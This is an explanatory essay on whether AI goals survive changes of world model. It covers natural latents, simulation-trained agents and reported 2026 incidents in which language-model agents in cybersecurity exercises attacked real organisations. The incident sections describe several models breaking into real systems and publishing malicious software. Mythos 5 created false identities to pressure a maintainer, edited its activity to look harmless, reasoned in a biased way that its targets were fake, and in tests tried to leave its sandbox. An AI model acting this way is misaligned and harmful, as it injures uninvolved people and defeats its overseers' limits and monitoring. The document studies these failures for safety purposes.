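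In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when a concept is certain to survive a change of world model. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations $X_1$ and $X_2$ but may explain them with different latent variables. The question is when Alice can be sure that Bob's variables determine hers, whatever his are. In a toy case from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice models some numbers as rolls of a biased die, and Bob predicts the same numbers with a big neural network.

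Wentworth and Lorell prove that she can if her variable $\Lambda$ meets two conditions. The first is *mediation*, which requires that $\Lambda$ accounts for everything the two observations have in common:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\, P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

The second is *redundancy*, which requires that either observation alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$. They write this as $H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0$, where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty in bits. They call a variable that meets both conditions a *natural latent*. Their main example is the temperature of a gas in a sealed container. Measuring any sizeable part of the gas gives the temperature of the whole, and once the temperature is known, the exact state of one part gives almost no information about the exact state of a distant part.

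Bob's variable must also account for everything that $X_1$ and $X_2$ have in common. Either observation reveals $\Lambda$, so $\Lambda$ is among the things they have in common, and Bob's variable has to contain it. The conditions are also necessary. Bob might use $X_1$ itself as his variable, since it trivially explains its own connection with $X_2$. Alice's variable is then a function of Bob's only if $X_1$ reveals it, and the same argument applies to $X_2$.

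Few real concepts meet the conditions exactly, so the proofs allow for errors. In one example, a coin has an unknown bias, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats the process. The two results nearly always agree, except when the coin is almost fair, and the remaining uncertainty is 0.058 bits. The theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines Carol's result to within about 0.12 bits. An agent that models the bias can therefore recover Carol's cruder concept almost perfectly.

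These results help with de Blanc's first example. His agent defined temperature by the movement of atoms, and the quantum model does not contain atoms. But if both models make the same predictions about measurements in two parts of the room, and the quantum model explains why those measurements agree with each other, then something in the quantum model must correspond to temperature. The agent could use that to restate its goal without mentioning atoms.

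Wentworth and Lorell's theorem does not help with the corridor, where the two models disagree about what happens when the robot pushes a box away from the middle. An agent often replaces its model because the old one made wrong predictions. But the theorem requires agreement only on the two chosen observations, so it can still apply to the parts of the world that the old model got right.

A natural latent may also fail to exist. Suppose two cameras each report whether a box is in the loading bay, each reports yes half the time, and they agree nine times in ten. Only a constant can be worked out with certainty from each report separately, and a constant does not explain why the reports agree. If $\Lambda$ is the first camera's report, the mediation condition holds, but the second report alone leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about $\Lambda$ out of a possible 1. It is still sensible to care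 whether the box is in the bay. Many more images from each camera might make the concept natural, just as 1,000 flips reveal more about a coin than one does.

The hypothesis about real minds needs evidence as well as proofs. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, that researchers have found human-like concepts inside neural networks, and that engineers can merge separately trained networks. This is good evidence that concepts often converge, but weaker evidence about very different minds, because today's networks mostly learn from pictures and text that people made. Their paper offers proofs and worked examples but no experiments on trained networks. Human concepts may not all be natural either, a subject Filan (2022) discusses with Wentworth in the interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*.

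Wentworth and Lorell add that even where a natural latent exists, two agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents. Even if an agent's new model is certain to contain the concept a programmer has in mind when telling it to make diamonds, the agent could still take the word "diamond" to mean whatever makes a stone sparkle.

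## Language-model agents that attacked real targets during simulated exercises

In 2026, several language models broke into real computer systems, or tried to, during exercises that their testers had built around simulated networks. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing and can explain the difference between a fire drill and a fire. Wei and colleagues needed probes to show that their block-pushing policy distinguished simulated images from real ones, whereas a language model can answer that question in words. Unlike de Blanc's agents, it also does not have to work out what its goal refers to after a change of physics.

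These models were working as *agents*, meaning they could use tools such as a command line or a web browser. An agent writes out some reasoning, called its *chain of thought*, then issues a command, reads the result and continues, sometimes for thousands of steps.

### The reality gap for language models

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* that developers of these agents are rediscovering a problem roboticists know well. They measure the gap much as Aljalbout and colleagues do, by how much worse a policy scores in real use than in simulation, and look for its causes in the same places roboticists do.

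| Where the gap arises | Robots | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Noisy or incomplete sensor readings | Typing errors, irrelevant text, requests in other languages |
| Action | Delayed or imprecise motors | Tools with similar or misleading names |
| Response of the world | Wrong masses or friction | Timeouts and incomplete replies |
| Reward | Rewards that leave out part of the task | Rewards that ignore cost and delay |

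Liu and colleagues cite a comparison in which GPT-5's error rate in using tools was 13.5 per cent when users wrote in English and 28.5 per cent when they wrote in Chinese. Models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but filled in Chinese words where the tool accepted only English ones. Liu and colleagues recommend remedies used in robotics, including domain randomization.

An agent can also do great damage when there is no gap in its performance between simulation and reality. A simulated company network can run the same software as a real one, so the same skills work on both, and an agent may score equally well on each. The score does not reflect the fact that the real computers belong to somebody.

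### Four models that left the exercise

In a *capture-the-flag* exercise, an agent has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve hidden text, the flag. Developers use these exercises to measure how dangerous a model could be, so they switch off the filters that block attacks in their released products. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, searched 141,006 runs of its own exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, which the first search had missed.

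Anthropic's prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left internet access open. No prompt listed the systems that a model was allowed to attack.

Claude Opus 4.7 was assigned to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In four runs, it failed to find the flag in the simulated network, came across the real company's website and broke into it. It wrote in its reasoning that the site and its users were real, but it did not stop in any of the runs. It assumed the company was part of the exercise because the name matched and it could reach the site from the exercise network.

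Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public registry, where 15 real systems installed it, and then entered a security company's database. Early in the run it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. When security companies' scanners installed the software, the model took the scanners for scripted actors.

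The third model was an unreleased research model about as capable as Mythos 5. The exercise shut down the model's target after 24 hours, and the model went looking for it on the internet. It tested at length whether the internet was real and decided that it was a sealed replica. It assumed that neighbouring computers were other contestants' targets and broke into one. Much later, it recognized the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

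An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the exercise, but another configuration error stopped the command from working. It then broke into a stranger's system and read one person's private information. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. It never described its surroundings as simulated, but it treated the stranger's system as part of the exercise. Only 1 per cent of its reasoning passages raised the possibility that the owner was not involved in the exercise.

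### From false belief to biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic thought these incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. Anthropic's own prompt had given the models a false belief, which was arguably reasonable for them to hold. Exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target did not prove that the simulation had ended. Anthropic also found it encouraging that the newest of the three models had stopped unprompted.

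By September, Anthropic had conceded that it should not have drawn strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from what Claude wrote. It now faulted the models for *biased reasoning* (interpreting evidence in whatever way let them carry on) and *recklessness* (being willing to continue the task even when this could cause harm). Anthropic still found no sign that any model had a goal beyond the exercise or had tried to hide what it was doing.

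Several experiments led to this change. In the simplest, the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident on its own, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly described the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1 per cent of its actions. For the stretch where the research model was deliberating, the corresponding figures were 66 and 31 per cent.

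The copies had not read the prompt, so some of this difference was justified. An agent that has been told it is in a simulation should need more evidence than one that has not. How much more depends on Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{real} \mid e_1,\dots,e_n)}{P(\text{simulated} \mid e_1,\dots,e_n)} = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{simulated})} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(e_i \mid \text{real})}{P(e_i \mid \text{simulated})}$$

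Suppose an agent trusts its prompt enough to give only a 1 per cent chance that the internet is real. It then sees ten independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds that the internet is real rise from 1:99 to about 10:1, a probability of 91 per cent. Because a very good simulator would get all ten details right, the evidence in the incident was not independent, and an agent may reasonably discount it. But evidence that is even slightly more likely on the real internet should never make an agent more certain that it is in a simulation.

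The researchers paused Mythos 5's transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had committed to publishing the software, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88 per cent of answers, but the figure was close to zero by the time it published. The figure rose to about 40 per cent after the model replaced its full history with a summary, which suggests that the accumulated transcript was influencing the answers.

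Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when the researchers described its answer as a private note, in 27 per cent of answers compared with 13 per cent normally. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56 per cent of cases. It stopped or reduced its activity in only 7 per cent.

### Replaying altered transcripts

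An agent's answers to questions do not show what it would have done in different circumstances. Anthropic's researchers therefore altered the transcripts, restarted the models from a chosen point and recorded what they did next. Another model simulated the tools' responses, so the replays did not affect real systems.

In replays, researchers inserted evidence that the internet was real, such as a genuine security certificate, just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. The model wrote that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays with this evidence, up from about 11 per cent without it. It took actions outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of replays in both cases.

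A blunt statement worked much better. With one added line stating that the computer was on the public internet and was not a replica, Mythos 5 never published its software by the original route. In 22 per cent of these replays, it looked for a simulated place to publish the software instead.

The researchers also tried reminding Mythos 5 that it could act only on systems named in its task. The model stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last thing in the transcript, in 40 per cent when three of its own turns followed the reminder, and in none without a reminder. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which a model continues mainly because it has already begun.

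The same method made the research model's good behaviour look less reliable. When the researchers replayed the moment at which it had recognized a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays. If every further stretch of ten actions had offered an independent 5.5 per cent chance, the probability of stopping within a hundred actions would be

$$1 - 0.945^{10} \approx 0.43$$

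Anthropic notes that the chances may not be independent, in which case the model could have continued indefinitely. The model always stopped when the researchers started its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, and never stopped when they started it with a statement that the environment was simulated. When the instructions offered a command for ending a broken exercise without penalty, the model used it in every replay, within four turns of losing its target.

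Opus 4.7 already knew that the target was real, and it responded instead to information about whether it had permission. In unaltered replays it acted against the real company 69 per cent of the time, and adding a record showing that the company had existed for years only lowered this to 67 per cent. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced it to 23 per cent, and most of the remaining actions only read data. A prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.

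Every replay starts from a transcript that already contains questionable behaviour, which may be part of the reason a model continues to behave that way. Comparing altered and unaltered transcripts is more informative than any single rate, because both have this flaw.

### Evidence from inside the network

Anthropic also looked for doubts that Mythos 5 had not written down. One tool, the *natural language autoencoder*, turns a network's internal activity into a short description. Mythos 5 called its environment simulated in connection with 234 actions, and for 44 of them the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. A second tool measures how closely the activity resembles what normally precedes a particular word. The activity resembled that before words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 per cent of positions where the model called the environment simulated, and at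 8.2 per cent in comparable text.

This is weak evidence, because the autoencoder can produce false descriptions and the second tool only scores single words. When Mythos 5 answered questions about possible harm, the autoencoder sometimes described it as building a justification for continuing, but it may only have been describing the text the model was writing. Anthropic treats the results as inconclusive, though they point in the same direction as the replays, which do not depend on interpreting the network's internals.

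Biased reasoning can also mislead an agent's supervisor. One of Anthropic's automatic monitors flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it read the transcript with the chain of thought, and about half when it read the transcript without it.

### The UK AI Security Institute's exercise

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also had an incident in July. Its *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs of an exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

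In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created false identities to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer, and when another person objected in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

UK AISI had deliberately given agents internet access so they could download tools, and a false assurance like the one in Anthropic's prompts does not seem to explain what happened. The task was difficult, and in some runs a faulty prompt also led the agent to think that no solution existed within the rules, but agents misbehaved in other runs where they had everything they needed. In August, UK AISI could not say when the agent had realized it was acting in the real world. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber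 test*, the agent described GitHub, the website that hosts the project, as "genuinely real" in its reasoning. It still seems to have concluded that the people there were part of the exercise.

In a milder case, Trajectory Labs reported that agents given a simulated copy of a website sought out the real one.

### Telling the agent that the target is a real person

UK AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of this incident on 23 October. The UK AISI analysis was *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). Agents write summaries when a transcript becomes too long to process, and the researchers took the one from just before the attack. They added up to 16 pieces of information to it, all stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let Mythos 5 continue with simulated tools, or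 asked it about the maintainer.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the rules. Even with all 16 additions, it went on to attack in every replay. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. They note that testers would normally put such a rule in the instructions, where it might have had more effect than in a summary.

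The same gap between answers and actions appeared in six of the seven models they tested this way, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but its size depended on the question. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 but not for the others.

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 often noted that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI. People who use such assistants have these files too, so the file does not help to show whether the maintainer was simulated. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and found that Mythos 5 used them more than any other model. Lack of ability is an unlikely cause, since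 less capable Claude models made fewer such errors. The researchers call this *motivated reasoning* and think the motive was probably to complete the task. However, they knew the right answer when they drew up the list, so they may have noticed bad arguments for the wrong answer more easily.

When Anthropic replayed the same incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time and three other models did so between 0 and 13 per cent, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

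METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents with access to the company's transcripts and employees. UK AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR for review.

### Other models in simulated replicas

Replays only continue one half-finished run, so both organisations also built new simulated exercises in which another AI model generated the surroundings. Anthropic built capture-the-flag tasks that a model could solve only by breaking the rules, and ordinary programming tasks that it could complete only by probing or breaking out of its *sandbox*, the sealed-off environment in which it works. Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 scenarios in which a model could attack an uninvolved third party. Each scenario starts with a summary of earlier failed attempts at the task. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model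 misbehaved.

| Model | Severely harmful act (Anthropic, capture the flag) | Attempt to leave the sandbox (Anthropic, programming) | Attempt to deliver malicious code (Järviniemi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39 | 35 | 8 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82 | 59 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31 | 15 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | 0 |
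| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 32 |

Mythos 5 has the highest rate in every column, although an older model, Sonnet 4.6, reached 70 per cent in the programming tasks. The ranking is more informative than the individual rates, because Opus 5 misbehaved in 31 per cent of runs in one set of scenarios and 1 per cent in another, and Anthropic warns that the model running its scenarios actively tried to provoke bad behaviour. The programming tasks show that the problem is not limited to hacking exercises. Anthropic similarly wrote in October that the underlying failures were "not necessarily specific to cyber incidents" (quoted in The Indian Express, *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*).

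When they held back, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra mostly wrote that the attack was harmful or outside the rules, while Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5's attack rate of zero is therefore not very reassuring, because a more capable model with the same attitude might overcome those obstacles.

Awareness of being tested can distort such rates in both directions. A model that correctly thinks a target is simulated may attack it even if it would not attack a real one. In every severely harmful run of Anthropic's capture-the-flag scenarios, the model claimed at some point that the situation was fake, which was true. GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tools' responses were fabricated in 89 per cent of Järviniemi and colleagues' runs, so its 32 per cent rate is hard to interpret. A model that suspects that its good behaviour is being tested may instead behave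 better than usual. Mythos 5 raised this suspicion in only 2 per cent of runs. The later Claude models raised it much more often, so their lower rates may reflect better behaviour, better detection of tests, or both.

Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise testers to count misbehaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even when the model has written that nothing is real. That statement can be wrong, as it was when Mythos 5 wrote it about a real person.

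### Training in places where nothing is real

Anthropic looked for the origin of the biased reasoning but did not find a single cause. It found that in about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it because the website or program was simulated. In one case, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's bank card and justified this by noting, correctly, that it was in a sandbox. Anthropic suggests that because so many training environments are simulations, its models may tend to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

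Friedl and colleagues describe this ambiguity. If every system in training is fake, an agent that wants only the flag and an agent that wants the flag without harming anybody behave the same way and earn the same reward. Training can separate them only with tasks in which going ahead is the wrong choice, like the levels that Abdel Sadek and colleagues call "distinguishing".

Anthropic had a few tasks of this kind. It made ordinary training tasks impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle, and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without. Employees found the version trained without them much more usable, and Anthropic's tests at the time showed it was only slightly less aligned, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers that choice a mistake.

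In a later experiment, the researchers went back to a midpoint of Mythos 5's training and continued with a larger and more varied set of alignment tasks. They scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The average was 5.2 at the midpoint, 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the version with more alignment tasks. These averages come from only 12 scenarios, each run five times. The result agrees with the experiments on games, in which agents needed enough training levels where pursuing the wrong goal reduced their reward to learn the intended one.

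### Mistaken belief, indifference or obedience

Mistaken belief explains part of every incident. The research model tested whether the internet was real, and it stopped whenever its reasoning began by stating that the internet was real. The false prompt made the mistake easy. But mistaken belief cannot explain the behavior of Opus 4.7, which knew that the company was real, and it is a poor explanation for Mythos 5. If a belief guides an action, changing the belief should change the action. Evidence that made Mythos 5 far more likely to write that its target might be real did not make it any less likely to proceed.

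Perhaps Mythos 5's goal was simply to get the flag, whether or not the target was real. This would explain why the 16 additions changed its answers but not its attacks, and why it never systematically tested its surroundings. But an indifferent agent would have no reason to stop when told in a single line that a computer is on the public internet, and even less reason to look for a simulated alternative. Nor would it need to argue so persistently that its targets were fake.

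As an explanation, obedience to the assigned task fits the older models best. Their instructions were to attack something, with no limit on where to stop. Opus 4.7 stopped when the operator forbade access, and the early Opus 4.6 tried to end the exercise when it could no longer reach its target. But an obedient agent should also obey limits, and a reminder had much less effect on Mythos 5 after three of the model's own turns. Mythos 5 seems to have given the order to find the flag more weight than the order to stay within bounds.

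All of these models had the concept of a real person. Mythos 5 often answered correctly when it was shown the evidence in isolation or asked a direct question, but its actions did not match its answers. Similarly, in CoinRun, the critic's value estimates were a poor guide to where the agent would go. A language model's answers about its goal can be equally misleading.

Under Shah and colleagues' definition, Mythos 5's behaviour is a good candidate for goal misgeneralization. With a better prompt, it behaved as intended in 90 per cent of replays, so it was capable of the intended task. Without that prompt, it competently pursued the flag by attacking real targets. Its learned goal could have been to get the flag by any route, or by any route that it could describe as part of the exercise. The two goals lead to the same attacks unless the evidence rules out every such description. When it did,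 Mythos 5 mostly gave up its attack, which favours the second goal. An agent with that goal benefits from even bad arguments that its target is simulated, because they let it describe the attack as part of the exercise.

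## A general agent raised in game worlds

Mythos 5 could say what a real person is because it had learned from human writing. Suppose an agent had never read any, but had learned everything by reinforcement learning in simulated worlds and become good at almost any task possible in them. Suppose its builders then gave it a robot body or a network connection. Nobody has built such an agent, but several real systems resemble it in some respect and suggest where its goals would come from.

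### XLand

In 2021 DeepMind built XLand, a program that generates three-dimensional worlds and games to play in them. A world is a walled landscape with coloured floors, up to three players and some loose objects. Each object is a cube, a sphere, a pyramid or a slab, and it is black, purple or yellow. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, express every goal through four relations (near, on, seeing and holding) and their opposites. A goal consists of one or more options, and each option is a list of relations that must hold at the same time. If $\phi_{ij}(s)$ is 1 when relation $j$ of option $i$ holds in the simulator's state $s$, and 0 otherwise, the reward at each step is

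$$r_g(s) = \max_i \, \min_j \, \phi_{ij}(s)$$

The minimum is 1 only if every relation in an option holds, and the maximum is 1 if this is true of at least one option. The player therefore gets a reward of 1 for every step when its goal is satisfied, so it gets the most reward by reaching the goal quickly and keeping it satisfied until the episode ends after two minutes.

The agents receive the goal, a picture from their own viewpoint, and a signal for whether they are holding something. They never receive the reward, so they have to recognize success from the scene. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) reports that they do, often by trying one thing after another in unfamiliar games and stopping when they reach a rewarding state. Each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million tasks, without recordings of people playing.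 The agents earned some reward in every test game that a person could solve, including hide and seek and capture the flag, which they had never played in training.

The XLand agent was trained much like the hypothetical one, although it is far less capable. Its goals involve yellow spheres and orange floors. The reward code can identify a yellow sphere because the program stores the shape and colour of every object, but it doesn't specify whether a real lemon would count as one.

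### SIMA 2 and generated worlds

SIMA 2 is more capable, but it learned from more than games. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) started with Gemini Flash-Lite, a Google model already trained on text and images. They trained it on recordings of people playing video games such as Valheim and No Man's Sky, mixed with Gemini's ordinary training data to preserve its language ability. The agent watches the screen and operates a keyboard and mouse. Finally, they trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks that each consisted of a saved game, an instruction and a function that checked for success.

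Such a function can check different things in different games. In DeepMind's own research worlds, the team's test programs read the positions of objects from the simulator's state, as in XLand. Commercial games do not usually expose their state, so there the programs look for text on the screen. They count "gather wood" as done when certain words appear, such as a message shown when the player has picked something up.

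SIMA 2 nevertheless understands much more by its instructions than this. When a user told it to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it reasoned that this meant the red house and went there. In Minecraft, which was not among its training games, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories. Its predecessor, which had learned language only from annotated gameplay, completed tasks in only two. Training on human text was not enough by itself either. Flash-Lite without the game training succeeded in only 3.2 per cent of the team's tasks in the training games.

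The team also put SIMA 2 into worlds generated by Genie 3. Genie 3 is a *learned simulator*, a neural network that produces each image from the earlier images and the player's actions. These worlds have no stored positions for reward code to read, so a second Gemini model watched a video of each attempt and scored it from 0 to 100. After practising in generated cities, SIMA 2 scored higher on most tasks in generated natural landscapes, where it had not practised.

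When the judge that scores an agent also supplies its training reward, a higher score could partly reflect skill at looking successful. The team ran a more independent check in ASKA, a Viking game that SIMA 2 had also never trained on. Gemini set the training tasks there and judged the results. People then gave the trained agent instructions themselves, and it got much further into the game than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

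### Learned simulators and physical robots

In *World-Gymnast*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a learned simulator to train a policy for a physical robot arm. They started with a version of OpenVLA-OFT that had learned by imitation. For each attempt, a video model trained on recordings of real robots generated what would happen next from a starting image and the policy's movements. OpenAI's GPT-4o then judged whether the video showed the task completed, and the policy earned 1 if it did and 0 if it did not. For comparison, they trained the same policy in SIMPLER, a conventional simulator of the same robot. The table gives success rates on the real arm, in per cent.

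| Task | Imitation only | Conventional simulator | Learned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40 | 34 | 58 |
| Close the drawer | 62 | 74 | 62 |
| Put the eggplant in the blue sink | 4 | 32 | 72 |
| Put the eggplant in the yellow basket | 8 | 40 | 78 |

The researchers treated the two simulators somewhat differently. In SIMPLER, the policy rarely completed any task except closing the drawer, so they rewarded partial progress. However, the SIMPLER training included copies of the exact test scenes, while the training in the learned simulator did not include these tasks.

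The video model produced only images of an eggplant, so the reward depended entirely on whether GPT-4o judged that the video looked right. The policy still put a real eggplant into a real sink most of the time. These tests could not show whether the policy's goal was to put the eggplant in the sink or to make the scene look that way, since a real eggplant in the sink achieves both.

The newest case comes closest to a general agent transferring from simulation to the real world. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.8-27B, a language model that writes out its reasoning, on simulated robot tasks without demonstrations. In each round the model takes in camera images, reasons in words and outputs the gripper's next position. It receives a reward of 1 if the simulator registers success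 by the end of the attempt.

They then connected the model to a real two-armed robot that it had never controlled. The tasks were to lift an object by 10 cm and to push three blocks into a row, both of which the model had practised in simulation on a different robot. The trained model succeeded in 18 of 30 trials, and the untrained model in none. With so few trials, the trained model's true success rate could be anywhere between about 42 and 75 per cent.

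A simulated test gives more evidence about the agent's goals. Zhou and colleagues' LIBERO-PRO includes scenes familiar from training, paired with an instruction for a different task. The imitation-trained policy π0.5 succeeded in 0.75 per cent of these attempts, and tended to carry out the task from training instead. Tang and colleagues' model succeeded in 57.4 per cent. They suggest that it kept the original language model's ability to understand instructions, and that reinforcement learning taught it to act on them. When they made the model reason less, its success on the standard tasks fell from 74.4 to 21.9 per cent.

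Both SIMA 2 and this model had learned from people what words like "house" and "block" mean before they were trained in a simulator. Their success is therefore weak evidence about an agent that learns only from a simulator.

### What a general agent must know

A more general agent would also know more about its world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this claim in *General agents contain world models*. They assume a world with finitely many states, in which the agent always knows the current state and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "reach the door, then press the button", or a choice between several sequences. Its *depth* is the number of steps. The agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ if, for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

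Let $P_{ss'}(a)$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Richens and colleagues show how to calculate an estimate $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ purely from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\big(1-P_{ss'}(a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method is to offer the agent a bet. Suppose a push moves a certain box with probability 0.8. The agent presses one of two buttons, then pushes the box ten times from the same spot. The left button wins if the box moves at most 7 times, and the right button wins if it moves more than 7 times. The chance of more than 7 is 68 per cent, so a perfect agent presses the right button. If the experimenter raises the limit to 8, the left button becomes the better bet, at 62 per cent, and the agent switches to it. From the limit at which the agent switches,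 the experimenter can infer that the box moves about 8 times in 10.

The formula gives the maximum error for an imperfect agent. If $\delta$ is 0.1 and the agent can handle goals of depth 101, its choices reveal the probability of 0.8 to within 0.06. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent only pursues goals it can reach with its next action, its choices may reveal nothing about how its world works. An agent may also not know about very rare events, because they hardly affect its success.

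They tested the method in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not strictly apply, but the estimates still became more accurate as the agents mastered deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided the failure rate is below one half, and to agents that cannot observe the whole state.

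When an agent's world is a simulator, its knowledge is about the simulator. In XLand, an object hit by a player's tagging gadget vanishes and reappears three seconds later at its starting position. An agent that can reach every kind of goal there must have learned this rule, because it affects which goals are within reach. The agent need not have learned anything about the computer that runs XLand, because the computer is not part of the world its actions change.

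The theorem's guarantee doesn't extend to environments other than the one the agent was in. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to a changed environment takes more knowledge than mastering new goals in an old one. An agent may know that two things always occur together without knowing whether one causes the other. In the hypothetical warehouse, a robot could plan perfectly because it knows that painted rectangles and loading zones go together, and still be wrong about what happens when somebody moves the paint.

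The theorem also doesn't identify the agent's goal, because the same world model can serve any goal. Engineers could use the method to check before deployment whether an agent's world model predicts that boxes will reappear, although so far it has only worked in tiny worlds. They would still have to determine the agent's goal separately.

Suppose an agent trained in a much larger version of XLand has the goal of getting the yellow sphere onto the orange floor. Its builders give it a robot body in a playroom with a yellow ball and an orange mat. The room also has a lemon in a bowl and a computer with XLand running on its screen.

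### The ball and the mat

The builders hope the agent will put the ball on the mat. The best reason to expect this is that round things rest on surfaces in both the game worlds and the real one. An agent that has handled spheres in thousands of different landscapes has had to learn what the spheres have in common, and the natural abstraction hypothesis makes it likely that the agent's concept of a sphere would fit real balls too.

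Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known argument against relying on this in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons for pessimism about AI. He claims that nobody knows how to use training signals to make a system's goals point at particular things in its environment, rather than at fairly shallow functions of its inputs and rewards. He allows that a system's goals might come to point at things in its environment by accident, as human goals partly do.

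Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, two alignment researchers, replied in the same year that humans are evidence against such pessimism. A brain also receives only nerve signals and its own internal rewards, yet most people grow up to care about their families, not just the sight of them. Turner and Pope argue that because this happens in nearly everyone, a dependable process must produce it, and researchers could study that process.

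Training in a simulator avoids part of the problem in Yudkowsky's argument. XLand computes the reward from the stored position of the sphere, whatever the agent's camera shows. An agent that turned its camera to a yellow patch on a wall would earn nothing, so training favours goals about spheres over goals about images, to the extent that the two lead to different behaviour in training. A reward based on GPT-4o or Gemini watching a video lacks this advantage. But XLand's reward only concerned simulated spheres, so it cannot have favoured goals about real balls over goals about other things that resemble the simulated ones.

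Turner and Pope's evidence also fits this case imperfectly, because children learn to care about their families in the same world where they later look after them, while the playroom robot has to keep its concern when it moves to a world it has never seen.

### The lemon and the screen

The agent might instead seek whatever looks most like its old surroundings. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (first released in 2022), Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann explain how trained networks could acquire goals that nobody intended. One reason is that a proxy may correlate with reward during training, as reaching the end of the level did in CoinRun.

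Spheres in XLand have an even colour and sharp edges. A scuffed tennis ball has neither, so a lemon may be the better match. An agent that relies on appearance might prefer the computer screen, where the yellow sphere looks exactly as it did in training. It could hold the orange mat up to the screen or carry the screen to the mat.

Engineers can reduce this risk with domain randomization, for example by including scuffed, faded and badly lit spheres, but it covers only the properties they think to vary. They can also continue training the agent in the new environment. An XLand agent improved greatly at a new simulated game after only about 30 minutes of further training, but a physical robot cannot practise at that speed, and somebody has to judge each attempt.

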